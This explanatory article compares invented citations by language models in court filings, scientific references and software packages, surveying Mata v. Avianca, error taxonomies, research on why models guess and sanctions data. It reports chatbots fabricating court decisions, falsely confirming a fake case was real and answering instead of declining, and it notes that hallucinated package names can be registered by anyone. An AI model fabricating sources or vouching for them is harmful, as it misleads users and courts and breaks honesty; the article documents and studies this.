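# Invented citations in court filings, science and software compared

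## What is an invented citation, and why do language models write them?

An invented citation is a reference to a court decision, a scientific paper or a software package that does not exist. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce them often enough that lawyers have filed them in court, researchers have published them and programmers have tried to install the packages. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text to write more text like it, and some of what it writes is fluent, confident and false. Such output is usually called hallucination. An invented citation should be the easiest kind to catch, because the reader can look up the source.

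A register is any list that people use to decide whether a source exists, and looking a source up in one is an existence check. How much the check reveals depends on what the reference contains, and references in law, science and software are structured very differently.

### Three references, taken apart

Here is a court decision that ChatGPT invented and a lawyer cited to a New York federal court in 2023, in the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*:

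> Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

The name gives the two parties. The middle part shows where the decision is printed, which here is volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, starting on page 1339. A "reporter" is a set of volumes of court decisions. The brackets contain the court, here the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. A lawyer who relies on one passage adds a second page number, called the pincite. In "516 F.3d 1237, 1254", the decision starts on page 1237 and the passage should be on page 1254.

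Lawyers look up such references in Westlaw and Lexis, which charge for access, or in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions that the nonprofit Free Law Project maintains. The judge in the lawsuit, P. Kevin Castel, had *Varghese* looked up part by part. Castel (2023) reported in *Order to Show Cause* that neither Westlaw nor Lexis has the case, and that the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit found no party of that name since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010. But page 1339 of that volume falls inside a different court's real decision, which Castel identified in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* as *J.D. v. Azar*. The fake opinion's docket number, the number a court assigns to a case when it arrives, also belonged to a real but unrelated case, *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. Anyone who typed in only the numbers would have found a case both times, so a check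 has to confirm that the name and the numbers match.

A reference to a paper has more parts:

> J. van der Geer, J.A.J. Hanraads and R.A. Lupton, "The art of writing a scientific article", *Journal of Science Communications*, vol. 163, no. 2 (2000), pp. 51–59.

The reference lists the authors and title, then the venue (here a journal), its volume and issue, the year and the pages. Many references also include a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page for the paper. Crossref keeps the records that publishers deposit when they register a DOI. OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar are free indexes that a reader can search by title or author.

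This paper does not exist either, and you can discover that from almost every part of the reference. The DOI link in Mindwise's *From how to write to how to cite* leads to a "DOI not found" message. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, noticed that the nearest real journal, the *Journal of Science Communication*, started only in 2002. They also found it odd that the cited journal had reached volume 163, when journals in its field normally print one volume a year, and that the second author seemed never to have published anything else. No language model produced this reference, and its origin is explained at the end of this section.

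A software reference can be as short as this:

> pip install securehashlib

A package is reusable code that a program fetches by name. In Python, the tool pip fetches packages by looking up their names in PyPI, the language's public registry. At the end of January 2025, PyPI listed 604,814 packages, and npm, the JavaScript registry, listed 3,391,235. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks a model for Python code "for making a password safe to store" and gets back code that relies on securehashlib, a plausible name for a package that does not exist.

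With a package there is no year, court or page to compare with the name. There is one word, and almost anybody can claim a word that nobody has registered yet. So whether a package exists can change overnight. Krishna and colleagues allow for this in their definition: they count a package as hallucinated even if the registry lists it, provided that someone first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. (Programmers also speak of a "phantom dependency". That is a different thing, a real package that a program uses without declaring it, often because some other package happened to bring it along.)

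### The ladder of errors

The crudest citation error is citing something that doesn't exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors found in US court filings into five types that can be roughly ranked. Most of the examples below come from the fake opinion *Varghese*, because it cited other cases and Castel checked those too.

1. The source does not exist. *Varghese* cites *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, which no court ever decided.
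2. The parts do not match. It cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, the name of a real Supreme Court decision of 1996, with the volume and page of a 2008 decision about the Miccosukee Tribe.
3. The page is wrong. In a test item that Liu and colleagues built, the citation points to page 511 for something on page 514.
4. The quotation is false. *Varghese* quotes the real decision *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* for words that are not in it.
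5. The source does not support the claim. It cites *Begier v. I.R.S.*, a real decision about payments to the tax authority, on the effect of a bankruptcy stay, which *Begier* does not discuss.

Looking up a citation in a register is enough to show that it is invented, or that it is mismatched, meaning its parts belong to different real sources. Finding a wrong page number, a false quotation or a misrepresented source requires reading the decision itself. Liu and colleagues counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names when they measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate citations, so they describe their result as a lower bound.

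One citation can have faults of several types. *Varghese* combines an invented name with a real address, but it counts as invented rather than mismatched because no case of that name exists. Packages are easier to classify because the name either exists or doesn't. If it exists, the main remaining question is whether the code matches the description in the model's answer.

### Why models write them

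A model that answers from its training alone looks nothing up. It writes a reference as it writes any other sentence, by continuing a pattern. Legal citations have a very regular form, "Somebody v. Somebody, number, F.3d, number", so the model nearly always gets the form right. But no pattern determines which names go with which numbers, because that depends on what a particular court did on a particular day.

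It is tempting to blame the habit of writing one word at a time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the cause lies elsewhere, and their argument does not depend on word-by-word prediction at all. It starts from a simpler task, in which a judge sees an even mix of true statements and plausible errors and has to sort them. Any language model can serve as that judge. One takes the probability that the model assigns to a statement and calls the statement valid if the probability exceeds a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

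> error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

The fraction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for every correct one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in real text. The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, pushes δ towards zero. With both terms small, the sorting error is the main one left. A model that cannot tell real statements from fake ones will write fakes, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

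For arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts, the error rate after that first stage should be at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many things in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear in it at all.

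I think this only partly explains invented references, because the theory's own originators set publications apart from such facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), where an earlier form of the birthday result first appeared, notes that authors and universities advertise their work. Even a paper that nobody cites therefore tends to appear more than once, on a CV, on an institutional web page and in several indexes, so there is "no inherent statistical necessity" for a model to invent its title. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. A model has a finite number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and they have to hold a great deal besides article titles.

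A small test in the 2025 paper fits that suggestion. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, with a different university and year. All three titles sound like computer science dissertations, but all are wrong. Large models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's dissertation. Three answers about one person prove little, but the contrast suggests that models are more likely to be wrong about real but obscure sources, where lawyers and researchers most want help.

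Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false statements, but a finished chatbot may still invent an answer instead of admitting that it has none. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate models. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a one-in-five chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Any chance of being right makes guessing score higher on average. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

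They propose stating a penalty in the test instructions. If the test asks for answers only above 90% confidence, a wrong answer should lose nine points. The same guess, with a one-in-five chance of being right, then loses seven points on average, so not answering scores higher. This argument from incentives is good, but it would be stronger with evidence that models trained under the new scoring invent fewer references.

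*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models answer when they should decline. Demir gave models passages from US court opinions and asked them to pick the holding, the legal point for which the passage cited an earlier case. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, and every item included the option "none of these". Six text-generating models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no correct one. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, did so in only 30%, but it also declined to answer 26% of the items that did have a correct holding, compared with fewer than 8% for the text-generating models. Demir ran the text-generating models at low reasoning settings, and picking a wrong holding from a list is not the same as making up a case, though in both the model answers when it should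 decline.

The lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT to "provide case law in support" of a legal position and then to "show me more cases". Such a request presupposes that the cases exist. If they don't, the only good answer is to say so, but Castel found that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

Language models do not inevitably invent citations. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know", but it would be much less useful than a chatbot. The practical question is how far a chatbot can rely on such a database.

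### What search changes

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which lets them copy a reference from a record instead of composing one. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search switched on. They gave the models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference to each in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographies. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct.

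In the incorrect citations, either a single detail was wrong, such as a page number, or the authors, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had substituted a different work. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models still relied on what they had learned in training. But the search engines probably explain some of the gap. GPT-5's score on AI papers fell from 59.7% for papers from 2025 to 34.6% for papers from 2026, although its training knowledge ended before 2025.

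Rao and Callison-Burch got better results with a tool that fetches the publisher's record without using a model. When the models revised their references against that record, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%. Every paper in the test was real, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model with search invents a source entirely. It does show that a model can have access to a register and still fail to copy from it faithfully.

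The legal evidence is similar. Demir cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. One public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them somebody cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. These figures don't show that search causes this second kind of error, since the tracker isn't limited to filings prepared with search tools. But a search tool can return a real case and describe it incorrectly, and checking that the case exists won't catch the error. The incentive to guess also remains when a search finds nothing.

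### Phantom references before AI

People cited nonexistent sources long before chatbots could generate them. Liu and colleagues point to *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, a federal case in Puerto Rico in which a December 2009 document discusses a made-up citation. They describe such fabrications as rare at the time.

The Van der Geer paper was cited for much longer. Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, came across it in the author guidelines of a journal from the publisher Elsevier and took it for the work of a former colleague, John van de Geer. He could not find the paper, but the Web of Science, a large citation index, showed nearly 400 articles that cited it. Anne-Wil Harzing, a management scholar who works with citation data, looked into who had cited it and found that nearly 90% of the citations came from conference papers, most of them in Procedia, a series of proceedings that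 Elsevier publishes.

The phantom reference came from a formatting template. Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference, and conference organisers passed it on in the sample document that authors were supposed to overwrite. Some authors forgot to delete it. Harzing managed to open 12 of the most-cited papers involved, and in nine of them it came first or last in the reference list, where a leftover would be. Fewer than 0.5% of Procedia's nearly 85,000 papers contained the mistake, so each conference editor was unlikely to see it.

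In eight of the 12 papers, the phantom reference was attached to a statement in the text. Harzing and Kroonenberg found it supporting claims about semiconductors and blood pressure, and could only guess that numbered references and a software bug were involved. A reader who glanced at the title would have seen that an essay on scientific writing was irrelevant to those claims. ChatGPT's *Varghese* had no such mismatch, because the model had composed it to fit the question. The phantom reference persisted even though it was easier to spot, and two years after the first investigation Harzing put its citations at over 500.

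## What invented case law have courts found, and how have they punished it?

Editors seldom noticed when researchers left Elsevier's sample reference in their papers. A lawyer who cites an invented case answers to a judge, who can impose a sanction ranging from a warning to a fine or the dismissal of the lawsuit. The first widely known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawsuit in which ChatGPT invented the case *Varghese*.

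### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. To save the claim, Mata's lawyers needed decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit.

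Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in New York's state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave only limited access to federal decisions. According to Castel's sanctions order, Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and family and thought it was "like a super search engine". A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style but looked up none of the cases. He filed it on 1 March 2023 with a declaration under penalty of perjury that its contents were true.

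Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of the missing ones. Castel also searched and could not find several. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions, and warned that he would dismiss the lawsuit if LoDuca refused.

The lawyers could still have avoided serious consequences at this point. Instead, LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit, written by Schwartz, with copies or excerpts of eight of the decisions, six of which ChatGPT had generated. LoDuca said in the affidavit that these might be incomplete because they showed only what an unnamed "online database" made available. He also said he had been unable to locate the ninth decision, *Zicherman*.

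The copies were poor fakes. *Varghese* begins as a lawsuit over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. *Petersen*, another of the six, cites itself as precedent. Castel thought anyone who read the opening passages of *Varghese* would have seen that it was nonsense.

On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, and three weeks later Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT. Schwartz swore that he had used ChatGPT "to supplement" other research, but conceded at the hearing on 8 June that he had done essentially no other research. He had also searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but did not disclose this. To show that ChatGPT had misled him, he included screenshots in his affidavit of its responses saying the case was real. In a later declaration he said that he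 had asked ChatGPT whether the case was real only after the May order, when he already suspected the answer.

On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He did not order them to pay Avianca's legal costs, because Avianca had not asked for them, or to take training on AI, because the firm had already arranged it. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April.

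### The duties behind the penalties

In US federal courts, the main duty to check citations comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Whoever signs a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. An invented decision is not existing law. The duty also binds people without lawyers, and it continues after the filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a bad citation can break the rule a second time.

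A judge can impose Rule 11 sanctions at the opponent's request or on the judge's own initiative. If the opponent asks, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that unreasonable conduct is enough. If the judge acts alone, as Castel did, there is no such grace period, and judges in New York must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith, which takes more than sloppy research. Schwartz's April affidavit met that test because by then he had good reason to think that *Varghese* and *Zicherman* did not exist and avoided confirming it. Castel reasoned that a poor inquiry might have been merely careless, but LoDuca had made none, so his bad faith began with the March brief.

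Lawyers' professional rules also require candour to courts. New York's rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave an earlier one uncorrected. Breaches can go to the bodies that license lawyers, which may impose penalties beyond the judge's fine. Castel also considered the crime of forging a federal judge's signature, but the fake opinions carried no signature or seal.

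Courts do not always require bad faith to sanction a lawyer. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained seven cases invented by ChatGPT, although she said she had not meant to mislead anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* explains that the court applied a rule on frivolous appeals, under which courts judge conduct objectively. That rule provides only for costs and lawyers' fees. EDRM's *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis* (2026) recounts that in *Whiting*, an appeals court that wanted to impose further sanctions relied on its inherent authority to protect its own proceedings.

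### The orders that followed

At least one court encountered invented citations shortly before *Mata*. In May 2023, an appeal court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a self-represented man named Nash, who had cited authorities that did not exist. The judges suspected that ChatGPT had helped with his later papers, but they imposed no penalty. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes the ruling in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which is the best record of such decisions.

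Severe penalties for lawyers also came early. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reviewed the orders behind some of the database's better-known entries. In *People v. Crabill*, five months after *Mata*, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended Crabill, a lawyer, for a year and a day, 90 days of which had to be served. Crabill had discovered the problem before a hearing, did not alert the court, and blamed a legal intern.

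By 2025 most lawyers had heard of the danger of invented citations, including the lawyer in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), a disability benefits case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona. The court's decision includes a table of all 19 citations in the lawyer's brief. Between five and seven were sound, and the other 12 or more were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. Only three were invented in the strict sense that the decisions did not exist, and the brief attributed them to three real judges of the same court. Most of the other faulty citations were to real decisions that lacked the quoted words or did not support the point.

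A contract lawyer wrote the brief, a supervising lawyer was supposed to spot-check its citations, and the firm's owner read it before signing. The firm had also sent the contract lawyer another court's warning about AI and nonexistent cases. None of this excused the owner, because the Supreme Court said in 1989 that under Rule 11 the person who signs a filing cannot leave the duty to check it to "some trusted subordinate".

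The owner apologised and, unlike Schwartz, did not keep defending the citations once they were challenged. In August 2025 the magistrate judge still removed her from the case, struck the brief and sent the order to her state bar. She also had to write to the three judges and send the order to every judge before whom she had a case. Charlotin notes that in January 2026 the court reversed all of the sanctions, then reinstated the removal and the striking of the brief on other grounds. The August order is still a good record of what was in the brief, but a poor guide to the penalties a lawyer faces for filing one like it.

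Judges had by then begun to doubt that fines were enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided three weeks before the Arizona order, a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded the lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. The judge relied on the court's inherent authority because Rule 11 did not apply to the motions containing the invented citations, which were about the exchange of evidence. Real decisions supported the same point, but this was "a stroke of pure luck", in words the Arizona court quoted with approval, and the judge refused to be more lenient because of it. Such leniency would only encourage lawyers who are already sure of the law to skip checking their citations.

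The largest sum in the database against a US lawyer is $110,204.38, imposed in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon over two orders, in December 2025 and March 2026. According to Vaquill, the lawyers' side had deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. The court did not accept this as a correction and called it a coverup.

Appeals courts have imposed much smaller fines. In *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations, using its inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process. The judges wrote that they would probably have imposed a smaller sanction had she "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". In June the Ninth Circuit fined each of the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* the same amount and suspended them from practice before the court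 for six months. They had filed a motion to correct their errors, and the court thought that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the use of AI and apologised in that motion.

The Supreme Court of Ohio issued one of the harshest penalties on 24 November 2026, when it suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the lawyer had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. The city objected, and a federal judge told her to produce the cases or explain why she could not. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. At a hearing, she offered three other decisions, with similar names or from different years and courts. She admitted only when the judge questioned her that she had used AI and could not find the four cases.

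The federal judge fined the lawyer $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month, which would have taken two and a half years, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing the following March. Her suspension can't be treated as the usual punishment for four invented citations, because the complaint covered five client matters and she owed more than $647,000 in judgments, nearly all from a dispute about a roof.

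Courts outside the United States have responded in similar ways. In November 2025, the UK's Upper Tribunal found one invented case and four misrepresented sources in a lawyer's filing in the *Munir* case against the Home Secretary, and referred the lawyer to the profession's regulator, according to Charlotin. In January 2026, a Tel Aviv court dismissed a claim after the claimant's lawyer cited an invented case. A Chilean court had fined a lawyer for doing the same the day before.

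The maximum penalty has risen steeply since *Mata*, but the typical fine has not. By Vaquill's count from October 2026, the database has 587 US entries that involve a lawyer, and 158 of them record a sum of money. These sums include both fines and awards of the opponent's fees, and their median is $3,000, less than the lawyers in *Mata* had to pay. The rise in penalties is easier to see in the other sanctions, such as removal from the case, referral to the bar and suspension.

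### How many cases, and whose

Charlotin's database counts decisions rather than individual citations. A decision qualifies if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. The material is usually a nonexistent case, but it can also be a false quotation or a misrepresented source. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was suspected but never confirmed. An entry may record a suspension, a warning or no consequence. The database omits invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention.

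At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions worldwide, some 90% of them from that year. By October 2026 the total had reached 2,203, and Demir reports that 1,264 of those decisions date from 2026.

Subtracting the 1,264 decisions from 2026 from the total of 2,203 leaves 939 from earlier years, which is 227 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Charlotin evidently found the others later. The database then held only about three quarters of the pre-2026 decisions now on record, and the figure for 2026 is probably too low for the same reason.

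In the United States, most of the entries involve people without lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 with a self-represented litigant, or 59% of the US total, and 587 with a lawyer. The proportion was about the same a year earlier, when Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 160 US cases with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers.

Judges usually treat self-represented litigants leniently. In the database as of late January 2026, 30 entries dated from 14 January onwards concern such litigants, in various countries. Half of those record a warning, and only two record any payment, one of them a $500 penalty. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports at least 24 fines against self-represented litigants in the United States since mid-2023, the largest above $66,000. Charlotin told the outlet that the invented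 material is often one factor among many in these sanctions, because many of the people fined also have a record of vexatious lawsuits.

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the lawyers' firms in the 114 cases and found 129, because some cases involved several. Half were lawyers practising alone, 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and two firms had more than a thousand. In 56% of the cases the lawyer represented the plaintiff, the side that brings the lawsuit.

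Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of any such sample even if their lawyers were no more careless than others. To compare the risk, we would need to know how many briefs each kind of firm files and how many of them involve AI, and the database contains neither figure. Large firms may also produce invented citations but catch them before filing, since they have more staff and better subscriptions. The finding is at least consistent with Schwartz's case, which began with a subscription that gave only limited access to federal cases.

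The orders give less detail about the software. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named a tool, 18 of them ChatGPT. In Vaquill's larger count a year later, 117 of the 587 lawyer entries named one. About half of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or the tools of Westlaw and Lexis. A firm that bans only ChatGPT therefore addresses only part of the problem.

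### Have the sanctions deterred anyone?

When the programmer Simon Willison wrote about invented citations in 2025, Charlotin's list had reached 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. He had expected the news about *Mata* in 2023 to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, an assumption he now called naive (Willison, 2025).

The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* argued that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". But the number of invented citations can rise even when sanctions work, because it depends on both how many people draft filings with AI and what share of them fail to check the result. Sanctions can only reduce the share. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and the share who skipped the check fell by half, there would be five times as many invented citations.

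Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so nobody can calculate what share of them contain invented cases. The count also rises because judges who have read about invented cases look for them, and because readers send Charlotin tips. Social Science Space described the 719 cases then on the list as a tiny fraction of US litigation, though it acknowledged that courts must have missed others. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) similarly cautions that the public record shows only the people who got caught, and only when the court reported it.

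One mildly hopeful sign is that the number of entries for US lawyers is growing more slowly. Vaquill counted 4 entries from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 10 October. At that pace 2026 would end with about 465, a little more than twice the figure for 2025, after a fifteenfold increase the year before. The slowdown could mean that lawyers are being deterred, that most of those who wanted to try AI had already done so, or that judges have lost interest in writing more opinions on the subject. Late additions will also raise the 2026 figure.

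Individual cases are more discouraging than the totals. The Arizona firm knew of the danger and had passed on a court's warning about it. The Ohio lawyer followed much the same course as the lawyers in *Mata*, more than two years after the order in that case became famous. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appear in more than one case, and one of them was called out in four within 30 days, though some of those briefs may have been filed before the first rebuke.

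A penalty influences only people who believe they are at risk. "I just never thought it could be made up," Schwartz testified. A self-represented litigant who has never read a sanctions order is in much the same position as Schwartz was in 2023, and Pfefferkorn is surely right that training lawyers will not reach that person. Most US entries involve people without lawyers, so even if every lawyer were deterred, more than half of the problem would remain.

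The way courts set penalties may also weaken their deterrent effect. *Mata*, *Fletcher* and *Lnu* all suggest that a lawyer who promptly admits the error can expect a lighter sanction. This gives lawyers a good reason to be honest once somebody has noticed the invented case, but less reason to look the case up before filing. Courts have sensible grounds for this leniency, since concealment wastes far more of everyone's time than the original error.

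### Rules that ask for the check itself

Some rule-makers have shifted from punishing invented citations to specifying what filers must verify. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. California requires its courts to adopt generative AI policies that address hallucinated output, and its State Bar has proposed adding to the duty of candour an obligation to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Demir notes that a Texas proposal would have everyone who signs a filing represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

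Some judges impose similar conditions on people who have already offended. In January 2026 a federal court in Georgia told a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every document he files there, confirming that he has personally checked all its citations and quotations. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*. Cronkite News (2025) reported that a South Florida lawyer who had used invented authorities in eight related cases must attach the sanctions order to every complaint he files in that district for two years.

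The obvious objection is that Rule 11 already requires all this. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury without opening any of the cases, and someone willing to do that will sign a second statement just as readily. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it.

The objection is strongest for lawyers, who know what a signature means. Florida's new wording is clearer for people without lawyers because it comes close to telling them to look up each case in a free database. "An inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" does not tell a layperson to do that. The new wording also leaves less to argue about afterwards, because a court can settle whether a case exists without asking what the filer believed.

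The Texas proposal would require more work, because filers who vouch for quotations and holdings would have to read the decisions. A Florida filer can meet most of the duty by looking up each citation.

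## Who catches an invented case in court, and who misses it?

Several people have a chance to look up the citations in a brief. In a typical American lawsuit, one lawyer drafts the brief, and another may supervise the work or sign it. The opposing lawyer reads it and responds. The judge rules with help from law clerks, usually recent graduates who research points of law and draft opinions, and the loser can then appeal. An invented case remains in a final ruling only if all of these people fail to catch it, but each of them has some reason to think that someone else has already checked.

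It is hard to say how often opponents or judges catch invented citations. Court decisions mention only the fakes that somebody noticed, so they can't show what share gets past a given check. Bloomberg Law reports that opponents "often" point out the fakes and that judges "sometimes" discover them, but gives no numbers.

### The lawyers who write and sign

The drafter can check citations most easily, because they know which passages came from a chatbot, and they also have the most to lose from an invented case. But checking takes time, and Liu and colleagues list several cases in which lawyers gave a lack of time as their excuse.

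A drafter who finds an invented case before filing deletes it, and nobody outside the firm hears about it. One catch in *Mata* is on record because it came after filing. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm against sanctions filed a brief that listed three of ChatGPT's invented cases among its authorities, then noticed the error and corrected it themselves. Castel mentioned the error as an example of the mischief that fake opinions can cause.

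Amir Mostafavi, who represented a leasing agent in a pay dispute, did try to check his work in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (California Court of Appeal, 2025). He wrote first drafts of two appeal briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He then filed the briefs without reading them. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, but a few did not exist.

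James Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, names the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, he concludes that "AI cannot verify AI". That is too sweeping, since most of the models Liu and colleagues gave a case-law search identified over 80% of nonexistent cases. Still, asking a second chatbot is no substitute for opening the decision.

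A supervising lawyer who checks a draft repeats work the client has already paid for, and the better the drafter usually is, the less worthwhile the second check seems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI, had more safeguards than most. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) describes mandatory training on hallucinations and an office manual that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm still filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, a partner, wrote to the judge to apologise.

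The lawyers who prepared the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy, and the firm's general review of legal citations also missed the errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related papers, including wrong volume numbers and quotations that aren't in the cited cases. It argues that people edit less thoroughly when software produces text that already looks finished. That may be right, but Dietderich attributed some of the errors to manual work, and the review missed those too.

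After the opposing lawyers pointed out the problem, Sullivan & Cromwell rechecked every filing in the matter and this time found more errors, all of them clerical. The firm could evidently catch mistakes once its lawyers expected to find some.

Out-of-state lawyers often have to work with a locally licensed lawyer, who may file a brief that somebody else wrote. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief in which the court found AI-generated authorities. The local lawyer said he had received it at the last minute, but took responsibility. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had violated conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. This seems fair to the local lawyer, though it also makes late delivery a partial excuse for not checking.

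### The opponent

The opponent has to read the brief anyway and gains the most from finding an invented case in it. Avianca's lawyers were the first to tell the court about the missing cases in *Mata*. In the Sullivan & Cromwell matter, the firm Boies Schiller Flexner spotted the errors.

Opponents can also get paid for what they find. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) gives several examples. An Oregon appeals court awarded just over $8,000 in legal fees to a party that had identified AI errors in the other side's brief. In a California case, *Support Community v. MPH International*, the plaintiff recovered fees and also faced a weaker motion, because the judge let the defendant refile it without the hallucinated cases but not add new ones. Bloomberg Law reports that in Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered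 their fake citations.

Lawyers who spot fake citations may have to report them more than once. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, one defendant's lawyers told another defendant's lawyer about numerous false citations and asked for a correction. When none came, they wrote to the judge, who eventually entered a default judgment, so the offending side lost without a trial. Reason's *Defense Counsel Estimated That 90% of the Citations He Used Were Accurate* (2026) covers a New York appeal in which Deutsche Bank identified six nonexistent cases. The other side called them citation or formatting errors, then cited more fake cases when opposing the bank's request for sanctions.

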